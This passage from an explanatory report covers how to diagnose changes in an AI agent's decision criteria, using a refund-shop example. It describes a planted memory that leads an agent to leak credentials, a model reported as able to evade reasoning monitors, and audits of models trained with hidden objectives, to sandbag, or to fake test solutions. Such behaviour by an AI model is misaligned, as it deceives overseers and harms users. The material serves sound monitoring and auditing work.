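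If the aim is to correct the agent and not just to diagnose it, a person can sometimes choose the intended goal directly. Armstrong and colleagues developed a program that used new CoinRun levels, without receiving any reward, to produce two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A person chose between two pictures, one for each goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. When it pursued both goals without a person choosing between them, it got the coin in 65.42%. The method is proprietary, and the researchers tested it only on this game.

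Extra cases can't narrow the possible decision rules to one. Suppose a shop tests its agent on requests with a receipt but no account, and on requests with an account but no receipt. If every receipt carries an order number, the agent may be looking for the number rather than the receipt. Very unusual combinations are also a poor guide to ordinary decisions, because the agent may handle them by a rule it never uses otherwise. However varied the cases are, they may not distinguish an agent's goals from its mistakes. That requires an assumption about the agent or evidence other than its decisions.

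## Finding the cause after an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the refund shop knows only that the record looks different from before. The agent may have changed its criterion, but the cause could also be a new coding program, a different mix of requests or an edited prompt. The shop should rule out these other causes first, because they are easier to check and probably more common.

### How many alarms are real

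Suppose a company monitors 1,000 agents, and five of them change their criterion in a given month. Its test detects 80% of real changes and gives a false alarm for 5% of the unchanged agents. It therefore produces 4 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 7% of the alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of agents that changed, s is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When changes are rare, it helps much more to lower f than to raise s. Perfect detection would bring the share of real alarms to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would bring it to 29%.

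False alarms take up staff time. In a survey by the security company Abnormal AI, described in Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, just over half of respondents said they typically need at least four hours to investigate and resolve an unusual pattern of behaviour by a person, ordinary software or an AI agent. At four hours each, the 54 alarms would take 216 hours, nearly all spent on agents that hadn't changed.

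Most alarms can turn out to be false. The data company Snowflake has a detector that checks the sequence of actions in an agent's session for cyber misuse. The company reviewed 610 flagged sessions from its internal data and confirmed misuse in 21 (3.4%). It classed two more as candidates and needed more context for 26. The other 561 (92%) were authorized engineering and security work, such as permission checks and troubleshooting, that resembled an attack.

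These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't present them as the detector's accuracy in production. They cover suspect sessions, not changes in an agent's criterion, and they don't measure how many cases the detector missed. But they show that how an action was carried out is a poor guide to whether it was legitimate. To judge legitimacy, the reviewers had to find out who had set the objective and whether the session stayed within what that person was allowed to do.

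A second check can remove many false alarms. If the company reran fixed test cases on the 54 flagged agents, with the same error rates as before, about three changed agents and two or three unchanged ones would still be flagged, so more than half of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. A holiday rush could cause false alarms in two tests that use the same log, but it couldn't affect fixed test cases.

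Google's Agent Anomaly Detection also works in stages. Statistical models scan all sessions for unusual ones, and a language model then reads those and explains its verdict. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a third layer, which examines individual tool calls. Google unveiled the system at the Cloud Next 26 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, and was offering it as a private preview in September 2026.

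Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has listed the whole catalogue. The statistical screen flags the repeated calls, and the language model classifies them as systematic copying of the catalogue. The system rates the finding as critical, with a probability of 95%. That seems too confident without more context, because an employee doing a stocktake might make the same requests.

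Google's documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The design is also better suited to detecting unusual sessions than gradual changes. If the refund agent becomes slightly stricter, the statistical screen may not flag any sessions, so the language model would not process them.

### The order of investigation

| Order | Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recording and coding | Run one version of the coding program on both periods and compare a sample with payment records |
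| 2 | Caseload | Compare the kinds of request, then the decisions within each kind |
| 3 | Tools and permissions | Compare the available actions, spending limits and tool errors |
| 4 | Prompt and memory | Compare the instructions and the stored notes that the agent read |
| 5 | Model version | Put the same cases to both versions |
| 6 | Criterion | Estimate the weights and thresholds, and look for evidence from inside the model |

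The order matters because errors near the top of the table can produce the same symptoms as the causes below them. For example, a faulty coding program can make an agent look stricter when it hasn't changed, while a real change in the agent has no effect on how the program codes an old transcript. The first three checks are also easy, since they mostly require logs the shop already has.

The prompt, the memory and the model are parts of the agent, so a change in one of them is consistent with a change of criterion and may explain it. If a manager added "be careful with late returns" to the prompt, the agent's threshold for late returns probably rose as intended. If the provider changed the model, the agent may have a new threshold, or it may have become worse at reading receipts.

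To detect unrecorded edits to a prompt, Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend storing a hash of each approved version. A hash is a short code that changes whenever the text does. Each time the agent runs, the software compares the stored hash with the hash of the prompt in use. A mismatch proves that someone edited the prompt, but not that the edit affected any decision.

Investigators shouldn't stop at the first cause they find. Suppose denials rose from 100 in 1,000 decisions to 130 in a later 1,000. The shop discovers that a software update miscoded 10 abandoned refunds as denials, and that a weaker mix of requests accounts for another 12. The remaining rise is 8 denials, or 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.9 to 3.5 points. The shop no longer has good evidence that the agent changed, but it can't rule out a change of three points.

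### Replaying old cases

If the first three checks don't explain the alarm, the shop can replay old requests on the old and new versions of the agent. When the prompt and the model both changed over the summer, it should run the same requests on all four combinations:

| Denial rate | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 10% | 11% |
| New prompt | 10% | 13% |

With the old model, the new prompt doesn't change the denial rate. With the old prompt, the new model raises it by one point. The other two points appear only when the new prompt and new model are used together. An investigator who restored only the old model would see denials fall by three points and conclude that the model caused the whole rise, but restoring only the old prompt would lower them by two points and suggest that the prompt caused most of it.

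Like fixed test cases, the replay needs recorded replies from the agent's tools. The record has no reply when the new version makes a request the old one didn't, such as looking up a customer's earlier returns. The shop can build a copy of its systems as they were in the spring, or it can end each replay at the first action that differs. The second method is simpler, but it measures only the next action, not the final decision.

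The shop should also replay some autumn requests, since the spring ones may lack newer kinds of cases, such as guest purchases. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the shop can't run it with the new prompt and has only its recorded answers.

### DriftGuard

An analyst can also replay one decision with a single element removed, such as an instruction, a tool or a stored memory, to see whether the agent still acts the same way.

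*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of an alarm among an agent's memories, the notes it saves from earlier tasks and consults later. The system is designed to find memories that an attacker planted or that mislead the agent. The paper uses "memory drift" to mean the effect of such a memory on a task, not a change in the agent's criterion over months.

In one illustrative example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless. Another looks routine but contains a payment address controlled by an attacker, and the agent sends the customer's credentials there. Changing the routine-looking memory prevents the theft, and changing any of the others does not, so a filter that ranks memories by how odd they look would pick the wrong one.

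To measure a memory's effect, DriftGuard restores the agent to its state just before an action and continues the task twice, once with all the memories intact and once after a language model has rewritten one memory to remove the suspected harmful part while keeping its ordinary facts. Both continuations use the same model, settings, tools and random seed. The action counts as changed if the agent picks a different tool, gives it different inputs, or changes the required steps or their order. DriftGuard also records whether the rewriting prevented an attack, prevented a rule violation or allowed a failed task to succeed.

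The method repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result because some randomness remains, but the majority can still be wrong. If an agent would act differently 20% of the time with no memories removed, at least two of the three comparisons would show a difference about 10% of the time. An analyst should therefore also replay the decision several times with every memory intact.

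With four memories per decision, the method requires twelve altered continuations, which takes too long when a customer is waiting. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the replay results to predict a memory's effect before the agent acts. In tests on three sets of attacks and three agents, it ranked a harmful memory above a harmless one 77% to 94% of the time. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude Opus 5 with a few examples, did so 68% to 85% of the time.

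However, only 3% to 11% of the memories the agents retrieved were harmful. At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless memories, the predictor flagged 48% to 73% of the harmful ones. These rates imply that only about 12% to 46% of the flagged memories were harmful, even in tests with many attacks. The replay is more useful for investigating an alarm because it measures a memory's effect instead of predicting it.

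Removing one element at a time can miss a cause that has a duplicate. If the agent has two stored notes that managers dislike late refunds, it may still deny the lamp request when only one is removed. The shop would have to remove both to see their effect. It would also have to write its own neutral versions of the notes, since DriftGuard's rewriting targets harmful content and these notes may contain none.

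### The agent's stated reasons

Replay can locate a change without showing what the agent now responds to. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This could help with changes that don't show up in the decisions. When the refund agent switched from receipts to accounts, its decisions stayed the same, but its reasoning might have begun to mention accounts.

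Narayanan and Nagaraj's hypothetical banking agent has the same problem, since it approves 73% of applications throughout while its reasons shift. They propose turning each chain of thought into an embedding and measuring

D = 1 − cosine similarity of g and p

Here g is the average embedding of explanations from a validation period, and p is the average for the agent's most recent explanations. People have checked some of the explanations from the validation period. D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. If D exceeds the threshold, there is a human review, and if it exceeds the threshold by more than 50%, the agent is taken out of service.

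Their calibration error, which gave false warnings for about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest risk tier, came from mismatched sample sizes. The live test compares an average of 500 explanations with an average of 100. The faulty calibration split the 500 into two halves of 250. Sampling error in such a comparison is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size:

faulty calibration: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

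live test: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

An unchanged agent's typical value of D was therefore 50% higher in the live test than in the calibration. Each simulated embedding had 128 numbers, so chance values of D varied by only about an eighth of their average, and nearly all the live-test values crossed the threshold. The corrected method repeatedly draws samples of 500 and 100 from the validation explanations and sets the threshold from the results.

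After the correction, all ten unchanged agents in the simulation stayed below their thresholds, and all seven changed agents exceeded theirs by a factor of 3.3 to 8.3. The test was easy because the embeddings were artificial, the shifts were large, and no language model wrote any reasoning.

After an update, a model may word the same reasons differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require a new baseline after every update, so their method can't compare the reasons given before and after it. The shop could instead use one fixed program to list the reasons in each explanation, such as the receipt or the customer's account, and compare how often each appears before and after the update.

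Neither method helps if the explanations are wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research that found that features of a question influenced a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning, and that the faithfulness of this reasoning varied with model size and task. They treat a shift in stated reasoning as grounds for a review, not proof that the underlying process changed.

The shop can test an explanation by changing the feature it mentions. Suppose the agent gives a missing receipt as the reason for 100 denials. The shop adds a receipt to each request and runs them all again. If 80 become approvals, receipts matter. If only five do, and about five also change when the shop reruns the requests unaltered, the stated reason probably didn't decide those cases. The missing receipt might still have been a reason, though, if the agent had a second one that was enough for a denial by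 itself.

Reasoning may also become less useful as evidence in newer models. Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, by reading its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes GPT-6 Astra's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI writes in its September 2026 safety report that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions.

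The report bases this mostly on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and judged Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. So the results don't show that Astra usually misstates its reasons. But if the shop moved its agent to a less monitorable model, a reason could disappear from the agent's explanations while still affecting its decisions.

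Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to follow. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy and extend this design until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They were worried mainly about that precedent, not necessarily about Astra itself.

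### Comparing two versions from the inside

Someone with access to both models can compare their internal features or circuits to find what differs, without relying on explanations. This method, called model diffing, usually requires the weights of both versions, so for a hosted model only the provider can do it.

The simplest method compares activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it reads. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 ordinary texts to models before and after fine-tuning, which is additional training for a particular purpose. For each of the first five token positions, j, they calculated

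δⱼ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

Researchers translated the difference between a model's activations before and after training into the words it most resembled. They also added this difference to the model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated what the training had changed. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words about cooking, even though the texts used to measure it had nothing to do with baking.

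In tests on 33 fine-tuned models, a language model investigator with these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models. The signal was strong partly because the training was narrow. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the signal, so the method may work less well on a provider's routine update.

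*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that each version of a model gives every possible next token in ordinary text, and counts which tokens gain the most. When the special training text was diluted with ordinary text, this beat the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as special text. On models with deliberately implanted biases, it found words related to more than a third of the biases. It needs only the models' token scores, but few commercial services provide even the highest ones.

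Crosscoders look for more specific differences. A crosscoder is a network that learns a dictionary of features, which are patterns in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature has one vector, d_A, for reconstructing the activations of model A and another, d_B, for model B. The relative size of the vectors indicates which model uses the feature:

A's share = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

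A share near 1 means that only model A uses the feature, and a share of 0.5 means both use it about equally. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because shared features help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model.

Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The features specific to Qwen included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and those specific to Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers about China, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour. In tests on artificial data, the reserved dictionary detected more of the real differences but also produced more false ones.

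For the refund agent, the provider might find that a feature for customer accounts had become more active by the autumn. This alone wouldn't prove that the agent now bases its decisions on the customer's account, since a feature can be active without affecting the decision. To test this, the provider would have to suppress the feature, replay the same requests and see whether the decisions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, also cautions that the extracted features may not match the model's representations, and that it is hard to tell which features in a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning.

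Comparing outputs is easier and often sufficient. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the same 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model summarise the differences. The preview version used tables in 13.9% of its answers and the stable version in 0.7%, a change Google hadn't documented.

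The same approach failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume every user was a woman. That assumption never appeared in its answers to these prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have, but they didn't test this.

### Auditing models with hidden objectives

Researchers can test whether internal access helps by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

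The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages and read its replies. This suggests that access to the weights and data matters, but only one team worked without it, and that team might have failed for other reasons. Since every successful team had both, it is also unclear how much each contributed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, less successful audit, in which a team tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests. According to Kocher and colleagues, the team classified only one of five models correctly. Several methods that examine a model's internals looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are weak evidence that the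 methods would have worked during the audit.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with a language model, so researchers can repeat an audit many times. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

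With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the audited model's internals. It uses another language model to write many different text openings, which the audited model then continues.

Tools that examine or alter activations helped with some models and hurt with others. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. An operator who doesn't know how a model acquired a behaviour therefore can't be sure that these tools will help.

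Some failures were the investigator's fault. In one case, a feature-extraction tool found a feature about the format of programming problems, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to pass tests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following it up. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

The benchmark task is also harder in one respect than the one facing the refund shop's provider, because the investigator had to find a hidden behaviour in a single model with no earlier version for comparison. If the provider knows the date of a change, it can compare the versions from before and after, and it can see from the replayed requests which decisions it needs to explain.
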